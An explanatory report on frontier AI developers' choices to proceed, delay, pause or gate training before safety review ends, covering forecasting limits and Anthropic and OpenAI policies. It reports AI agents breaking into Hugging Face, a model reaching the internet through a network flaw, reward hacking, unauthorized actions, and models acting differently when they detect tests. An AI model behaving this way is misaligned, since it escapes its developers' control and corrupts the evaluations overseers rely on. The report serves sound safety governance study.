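# Whether to start training the next AI model before safety review is finished: proceeding, pausing and gating compute at frontier developers

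## What is decided, and when, on the way from one model to the next?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies train such models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Before releasing one, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The developer also tests the safeguards that should keep those abilities from doing harm: security, containment, monitoring, limits on use and alignment training (training a model to act as its developer intends). The developer is often ready to train its next model before this review is over, and then has to decide whether to start anyway.

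In 2026, two companies publicly chose to hold back training, though they held back different kinds of work at different stages. OpenAI held back some of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### How a model comes into being

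Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, a vast set of numbers. The final weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. A newly pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information and continues documents well, but it is awkward to use because it carries out tasks badly.

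Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and an automatic grader scores the results. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Models gain much of their skill as agents, systems that work through many steps on their own, at this stage. They also pick up some bad habits, including reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way that nobody intended, for instance by tampering with the test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which cover only the RL stage, start from the problem that a model learns to cheat when a run rewards cheating.

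Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Engineers can test a checkpoint while training continues, or go back to it if something goes wrong. OpenAI also suggests using checkpoints to attack the developer's own containment, to find weaknesses before a stronger version does. It has agreed to give checkpoints to outside assessors, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

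In a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the usual order as months of pretraining, then further training with reinforcement learning, then tests inside and outside the company. There is usually also a period of internal deployment between training and release, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work, and some models are never released after it.

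The word "deployment" is ambiguous. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and they mainly meant internal deployment. In ordinary speech, it mostly means a public launch. A company that promises a check "before deployment" could mean either, and a model can be used internally for months before its public launch.

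### Five points at which a developer can hold work

1. Starting pretraining. The developer commits a very large block of computation to one design and one body of data. The new model does not exist yet, so the evidence about it consists of forecasts, small trial models and whatever the company knows about the previous generation.
2. Continuing past a checkpoint. Part of the model now exists. The developer can test it and decide whether to spend the rest of the planned computation.
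3. Starting a large RL run. The pretrained model is about to get tools and a great deal of practice in using them.
4. Allowing internal use. Staff connect the model to their code and their daily work.
5. Releasing. Customers or the public get access.

Buhl and colleagues call such choices "go/no go" decisions. Their main example is deployment, but they note that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting) could also inform the decision whether to begin a training run.

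Companies divide the process differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Those reviews fall at points 4 and 5. Pretraining and RL are both part of "research", so a developer that held reviews only between stages could pass the first three points without one. OpenAI has also paused work during the research stage and says it evaluates models there, but readers of any such policy should check which of the five points it covers.

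### Why one review is still open when the next run is due

The timeline below shows two model generations, A and B, based on four months of pretraining, about four months of RL and two months of final review. These lengths are invented and rounded because developers publish little about their real schedules.

| Month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Pretraining | Early research |
| 5 | First RL runs | Small trial models, choice of data |
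| 6 | RL continues; first safety tests on checkpoints | Final design; computing cluster ready |
| 7 | Largest RL run starts | Pretraining starts |
| 8 | Largest RL run ends; staff begin to use the model | Pretraining |
| 9 | Full safety review of the nearly finished model | Pretraining; tests on a checkpoint |
| 10 | Review ends; release | Pretraining ends |
| 11 | Monitoring of public use | First RL runs |

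At the start of month 7, someone has to decide whether to begin pretraining B. By then, A's largest RL run hasn't happened, and its full review is still two months away. If the company waited for that review to end, B's pretraining would start in month 11, and the time between the start of one generation and the next would grow from six months to ten.

In the table, A's review ends just before B's first RL runs, so the company can still use what it learns about A when it trains B to act. That reduces the risk of the overlap, provided that most of the danger comes with RL. But a developer that finds a problem with its pretraining data or algorithms in month 10 has already pretrained B without the fix. Mathur reports that Anthropic is working on both areas, by reworking its pretraining data to improve alignment and by assessing major algorithmic advances for safety before it builds them into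 training.

Real schedules are messier, but they also show this overlap. *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency) reports that when Anthropic was due to begin pretraining, it had also postponed the launch of some models and the full internal deployment of an advanced one, to test it further and strengthen monitoring. Anthropic therefore faced the questions at points 4 and 5 for existing models at the same time as the question at point 1 for their successor.

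Hardware is one reason for working this way. A developer books or builds a large cluster of chips well ahead of a run and pays for it whether or not the run takes place. The cost of waiting is easy to overstate, though, because the same chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay.

Staffing also favors starting B once A moves on to RL. Mathur's report names separate teams for pretraining, RL and inference (running a finished model), and by then the pretraining team has little left to do on A, so B is the obvious next job. Companies can reassign people instead, though this has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after Claude models took unauthorized actions, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams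 and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. It also reports that product teams stopped developing new features during this time.

The hardest obstacle to early safety review is that many tests need something close to the finished model. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may fail a hacking test simply because it cannot yet follow instructions or use a terminal, but the same model may pass after reinforcement learning. An early test can reveal a dangerous capability, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the finished model is safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that seven of twelve companies' policies addressed this problem by aiming for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities.

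Some safety work can be done before the model is trained. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from practice in aviation and nuclear power, argues for doing risk management before the final training run, partly because that lightens the burden later. A company can secure its cluster, set up monitoring and write down which test results would make it stop. In the timeline, that work belongs in months 5 and 6, so a developer that has left it until month 9 can't reasonably attribute the delay to the overlap.

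### Proceeding, delaying, pausing and gating

For example, at the third of the five points, a developer might have a pretrained model and a large RL run planned for 1 March while the review of the previous model is still open.

Proceeding means starting the run on 1 March while the review continues. Delaying means putting off the start past 1 March. A pause stops a run, or a whole class of work, that is already under way. For example, the run might start on time, but on 20 March a monitor detects the model probing the network, and engineers halt the run and keep the last checkpoint. A gate is a condition that the run must meet before it gets its next share of compute or moves to its next stage. The developer might start on 1 March with a tenth of the planned compute, test the resulting checkpoint, and release the next share only if the results meet a standard that it wrote down in February.

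Companies and newspapers use these words loosely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both "paused training" while a good deal of their training carried on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes both a pause and a delay at OpenAI that August. The company paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned RL run was also "on hold", which was a delay because the run had not started. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, to gather evidence on whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic's pauses covered some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, while the company added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

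A delay lasts until a set date and a gate holds until a condition is met, but a plan can combine the two. Anthropic attached a loose condition to a date when it named January for its next pretraining run and added that it might wait longer if the safety and security work had not produced proper results by then. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early official statement of the idea, describes a stricter version in which developers set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular mitigations at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if those mitigations are missing. The readiness to pause is essential, because a gate has no effect unless someone is willing to withhold the compute after a failed test.

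### What a check at release would miss

A safety check at release matters because that is when the most people gain access to a model. Some of the harm can come earlier, though, so relying on that check alone would be much simpler but would leave earlier risks unaddressed. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, reflects this in part. For models at the level it calls High, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. At the level above, Critical, it must also do so during development, whether or not it ever plans to release the model.

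Theft is the risk that starts earliest. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's limits on use, and a checkpoint from late in pretraining already contains much of what the developer paid for. The thief could be an outside hacker or an employee. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the case of an insider passing a model's weights to a foreign government. Security therefore has to be in place when pretraining begins, months before a release review would happen. Companies broadly accept this on paper. METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of the twelve policies. Anthropic has gone further and set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.

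The risk of the model itself taking harmful actions arises mainly in RL runs. During pretraining the model predicts text from a fixed collection, and it can't act on a computer or network unless somebody connects a checkpoint to tools for a test. An RL run lets the model act many thousands of times and rewards it for getting results. On 20 September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's disclosures. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation rather than a training run, but it also involved a capable model with tools and a score to maximise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it in Transformer to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. OpenAI now thinks frontier training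 should have no live internet access.

Internal use carries a different risk, because the developer deliberately gives the model more access. IT之家 notes that once a model is in internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. The model may also be helping to build its own successor. Anthropic said publicly in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. Transformer suggests that a model with hidden faults could falsify numbers in an experiment, hide awkward results or steer researchers towards dead ends. This is conjecture, and much less well supported than the risk of a break-out, which has already happened, but such behaviour would also be far harder to notice.

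A release check can miss this kind of use because the model may never be released. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* repeats a claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, in 2024, kept it in-house, and used it to produce training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim is second-hand, and other outlets had reported disappointing training runs instead. If the claim is right, the larger model shaped a product the public used, though it never came up for release itself.

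Internal use also makes it harder to treat pretraining as the low-risk stage and RL as the risky one. In the timeline, staff start using A in month 8, before its full review and in the middle of B's pretraining. B cannot act on anything then, but A could already be writing code for B's training and checking B's data. UA.News reports that Anthropic is going to test a 14-day wait before it uses new advanced models to improve future ones, which would put a short gap between internal access and this use.

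## How much can be known about a model before it is trained?

Before pretraining begins, a reviewer has to rely on test results for the previous model, small trial models built to the new design, and scaling laws, which are formulas for how much a model improves with more computation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists outside research, expert advice, serious incidents and experience with other models already in use as sources for the company's risk assessments. A reviewer can use this evidence to forecast one number very well, but it is a rather poor guide to most of what matters for safety.

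### What a scaling law predicts

That number is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, average this over a great many tokens, and the result is the loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale (e raised to the power of the loss), and lower is better for both. The usual formula is:

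loss = E + a·C^(−b)

C is training computation. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict text perfectly. a sets the size of the avoidable loss, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Engineers estimate E, a and b by training small models of several sizes and fitting a curve to their losses. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer version, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. C is roughly 6ND, so the longer formula reduces to the shorter one once a developer has chosen the best balance of N and D for its computation budget.

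Suppose, with invented constants, that a model's loss is 1.7 + 0.3C^−0.15, where C is its training computation relative to the previous model's. Trial models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that computation would have losses of about 2.55, 2.30 and 2.12, and the previous model would have a loss of 2.00. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 29% of the avoidable loss, which is the part above 1.7. The forecast for a run ten times larger than the last is a loss of about 1.91, and perplexity would fall from about 7.4 to 6.8. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, says that developers can predict overall loss before training, but that sudden transitions make this kind of extrapolation fail for individual abilities.

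Loss is an average over tokens, so the same fall from 2.00 to 1.91 could come from slightly better guesses across all ordinary prose, or partly from a big improvement on the tiny share of tokens that belong to working attack code. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give this averaging as one reason why loss is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. They note that some tasks improve steadily as models grow, while others level off or even get worse.

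Gradual improvement can also look sudden when a task is long. Suppose that a cyberattack takes 20 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 98% it completes 67%. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have seen almost none before the model became dangerous, and would have missed its steady improvement on the individual steps.

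Researchers disagree about how much of the surprise comes from the choice of measure. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) cites two papers from 2022 which found that large models' abilities could not be predicted from small models, and four later ones which attributed the surprise to the metrics and argued that prediction is possible. The attack example fits both views. A forecaster who scored each step separately would have predicted the rise, but she would need to know the steps in advance and have a way to score each one. That is feasible for long multiplication but much harder for an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

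### How large the errors are

Recent studies have tried to forecast abilities directly, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

About six months later, the same three researchers and two colleagues did better. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on results from open-source checkpoints and used it to extend the curve, instead of relying on a fixed formula. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual S-shaped scaling law, and it also worked on families of models that weren't in its training data. These forecasts are good, but the method extrapolates a series of results, so it suits a run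 that has already produced a few checkpoints better than one that hasn't started. The average error across 66 tasks can also be low when the error is large on the one task that a safety reviewer cares about.

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the abilities of frontier agents. They first tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of 0.119, or about 12 percentage points. The best method had an error of 0.082. It used a model's release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. A release date is a decent proxy for what the industry has learned by then, but a developer can't use it to predict whether its own next run, with a new design and ten times the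 compute, will land on the trend or well above it.

Their forecasts show how quickly uncertainty grows for harder tests. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they also forecast that agents would match human experts in December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Such forecasts may help a government plan, but they are almost useless for deciding whether a training run can start next month.

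Narrower forecasts do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a law, fitted only to small models, that predicts whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times more compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a training run will form induction heads, which are simple mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The method passed a blind test whose terms were fixed beforehand. However, it relies on a signal from inside the model during training, so it can't be used before training starts, and induction heads are far simpler than the ability to break into a network.

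There is much less evidence on dangerous abilities themselves. The most direct test is an uplift study, in which people attempt a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with and without a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating a new model's uplift from its ordinary benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to studies of older models. The idea is sensible but only a proposal, and the new model must exist before anyone can collect its scores.

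*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether forecasters can predict, from the training data and the model, how the model will misbehave after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data). Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions on 17 models and 16 kinds of failure. It reserves the five most capable models for the final test, to imitate a developer who must predict a strong model's behaviour from weaker ones. This is the right set-up for the problem, although fine-tuning a known model is a much smaller step than pretraining a new one.

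Forecasts can also underestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined a method that scores how close a model comes to failing on each test input and extrapolates from the worst scores to rare failures in use. For all eleven models tested, the method underestimated the chance that a reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum improved the forecast for language models of up to 8 billion weights by fine-tuning the models themselves. If a reviewer underestimates how often the previous model fails, the forecast for its successor will also start too low.

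### Testing at fixed steps

A developer can respond to poor long-range forecasts by making only short ones. It tests a model, lets training grow by a fixed factor, and tests again. The factor usually refers to effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, each unit of computation used with that method counts as three. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify when or how often to test, and the next section covers the intervals.

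This approach requires a margin of safety. Suppose a developer judges that a model scoring 80% on its hacking tests would be dangerous without stronger safeguards, and that one step of compute could add up to 20 points. The developer then has to act at 60%, because a model that scores 65% today could pass 80% before the next test. If the model scores 45%, training can continue. The 20-point margin is itself a forecast, and this kind of forecast fails when an ability appears suddenly. Smaller steps of compute need a smaller margin but require more frequent testing.

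If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a k-fold increase takes 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months. One case in the table assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms contribute another factor of three, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A slower case is based on an older estimate, cited by Pimpale and colleagues, that the compute in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months.

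| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a 4x step | Time for a 2x step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (compute only, slower estimate) | about 18 months | about 9 months |
| 5x (compute only) | about 10 months | about 5 months |
| 15x (5x compute, 3x algorithms) | about 6 months | about 3 months |

Automated test suites fit into any of these intervals, but thorough assessments may not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. That assessment covers far more than a capability test, but its length is a fair guide to how long careful outside work takes. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises about 2.5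 times in four months, so the frontier would move by more than one 2x step before the team had finished.

The calendar figures are also averages, and compute grows unevenly over time. A pretraining run with ten times the compute of the last tested model, spread evenly over four months, would pass twice that model's compute after three and a half weeks, four times after seven weeks, and eight times after fourteen. A developer that strictly followed its step rule would need test results within weeks, or would have to pause the run until they arrived. A developer that tests only finished models has in practice accepted a tenfold step.

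### Abilities that the tests of the last model missed

All of these forecasts start from what the previous model can do, and testers often don't know that very well. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and enough time. When Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), the model solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2% with no change to the weights.

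A gap of that size would use up the whole margin in the hacking example. The model scored 45%, which was 35 points below the danger line, and one step of compute might add 20 points. If better tools could add another 29, the model could reach 94%, well past the line. Results on software bugs may not carry over to break-ins, and testers at a frontier company should do better than a deliberately simple scaffold. But the developer can safely continue from 45% only if its testers have underestimated the model's score by less than 15 points.

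Training after pretraining makes a model's capabilities even harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies which found that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so models pretrained with similar compute end up very different. Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute in their forecasts and warned that models which reason at length before answering might progress faster than predicted. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

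Even experts who test the same finished model can disagree about its abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two of its models, describes mixed biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the model weak overall at devising threats. A reviewer projecting the next model's abilities from this one would first have to choose among these results.

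*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that the science of such evaluations is at an early stage and that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after deployment. A company that starts its next training run before staff or customers have used the last model for long gives up some of the evidence that use would provide.

### Models that recognise a test

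A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. This matters most for alignment tests, because they measure what the model tends to do.

One fear is that models behave well only while someone is examining them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, gives this some support. Training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%, but the share of cases in which o3 said it suspected a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think this greater awareness probably explains part of the improvement. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning and fell when they added them, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic similarly found that suppressing a Claude model's internal representation of being tested moderately increased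 its misaligned behaviour, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

A larger comparison from late 2026, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite. All six models it covered did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether agents respect warnings. In 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated.

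Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which they told the agents about the test directly. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. They caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

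Across these studies, models have sometimes looked safer under test than in use and sometimes less safe, so a reviewer can't apply a standard correction, such as subtracting 20 points from every score. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation also detects tests more readily, and a setting that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. A developer that reuses old tests on a new model therefore can't be sure that a change in the score reflects a change in how the model behaves outside the tests.

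### How far checkpoints and smaller runs help

A developer that wants to start on time can reasonably reply to much of this that it doesn't have to predict the finished model on day one. It can test checkpoints during pretraining and try out reinforcement learning on a small scale before the largest RL run.

As pretraining proceeds, forecasts have less far to extrapolate. Before a run ten times larger than the last one, the forecast has to cover a factor of ten in compute. Once a quarter of the planned compute has been used, it has to cover only a factor of four, which is the range of the small-model law described earlier, and at the halfway point a factor of two. The review in *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work which found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, although some runs differed substantially. This makes earlier runs a reasonable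 guide, but it doesn't establish that such a law holds for hacking or weapons skills in a frontier model. A half-trained checkpoint also still can't use tools well enough to show what it will do after RL.

Smaller RL runs, such as those OpenAI continued while its largest was on hold, fill part of that gap. They are good at exposing faults in the set-up, such as a grader that rewards cheating, an insecure sandbox or a monitor that misses obvious misbehaviour, because a weaker or less trained model can often run into them too.

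Before training, developers can know less about behaviour that appears only in more capable models or during much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for very long periods failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, partly because it kept trying where earlier models gave up. The Apollo collaboration found much more test awareness in an experimental RL run aimed at capabilities, so further RL could also make the tests less reliable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to build safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

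A small RL run can support a decision to try a somewhat larger one, with tests in between, but it is weak grounds for approving a run many times its size in a single step. Before pretraining starts, there are no checkpoints or RL trials of the new model, so a developer that plans to rely on them has to begin the run and be prepared to stop it.

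## What have developers promised about stopping training?

Developers start training runs before they can know how the model will turn out, so they need a rule for stopping them. Most frontier companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) to safeguards and to decisions about development and release. These frameworks tend to cover release in detail, but their clauses about training are often only a sentence or two long. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their training clauses since 2023.

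### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do when a model reached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

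Developing a model includes training it, so this is a promise to stop a training run or not to start one. But the promise is voluntary, and how much it restricts a company depends on the thresholds the company sets and how it judges its own safeguards. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", a qualification they did not attach to assessment before deployment. A company could keep to the wording while setting a very high threshold or leaving most of its tests until training had finished.

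### Anthropic's duty to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and listed the measures required at each. If a model's abilities reached a new level before those measures were ready, Anthropic would have to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause development.

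Anthropic's original policy included a safety margin. The company would test its models at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, and it designed the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level.

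Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the duty but loosened these testing rules. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise figure. It kept the fourfold step as a trigger for testing, but raised the other trigger from three months' worth of accumulated improvements after pretraining to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing.

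By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy specified when Anthropic would pause training. If an existing model needed the stricter ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic did not yet meet it, the company would compare any new model with the existing one during pretraining. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the standard was in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures if these gave the same level of assurance.

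A company can also make a duty like this easier to meet by changing the standard that the duty refers to. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security to withstand all but the most sophisticated state-backed attackers, but version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question mostly didn't depend on theft. Two months earlier, it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

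The old policy also had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed for a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

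### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 as a comprehensive rewrite. Four smaller updates followed, the last of them version 3.4 in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the risk to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

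The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, if an AI system could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves could use the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security against very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It says it can't commit unilaterally to the industry recommendations, and its own plans don't include a promise to stop training at this threshold.

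Anthropic replaced the old lists of required measures with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as goals to be graded against, "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why the company thinks the risks of its models are justified. They must cover all public models, and any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models already covered. They need not cover a model still in pretraining, because nobody has deployed it. Anthropic also removed the fourfold compute step, so the current policy has no fixed point during a training run at which the company must test the unfinished model.

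The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any development plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. The old footnote did not require the company's leaders to endorse that argument.

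### When Anthropic must still delay

The policy's remaining duties to hold back development are in an appendix. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger them.

Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, and if its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

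If a rival is instead three months behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic is not clearly alone and its competitors are not all safe, so neither duty applies. Anthropic could go on training without a strong argument of its own. This is close to the situation Amodei describes, since Mathur reports that he thinks the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies.

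In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances, and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This expresses an intention, so the company could decide against a pause without breaking the policy.

### Whether the remaining duty already applies

Anthropic regards the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic has observed or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year at the doubled pace.

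The July revision clarified that AI tools could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting the threshold. If growth in chips slowed and automation made up the difference, overall progress would stay constant and Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. However, the revision makes the remaining duties to delay harder to trigger.

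On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026) quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July had already crossed it. METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

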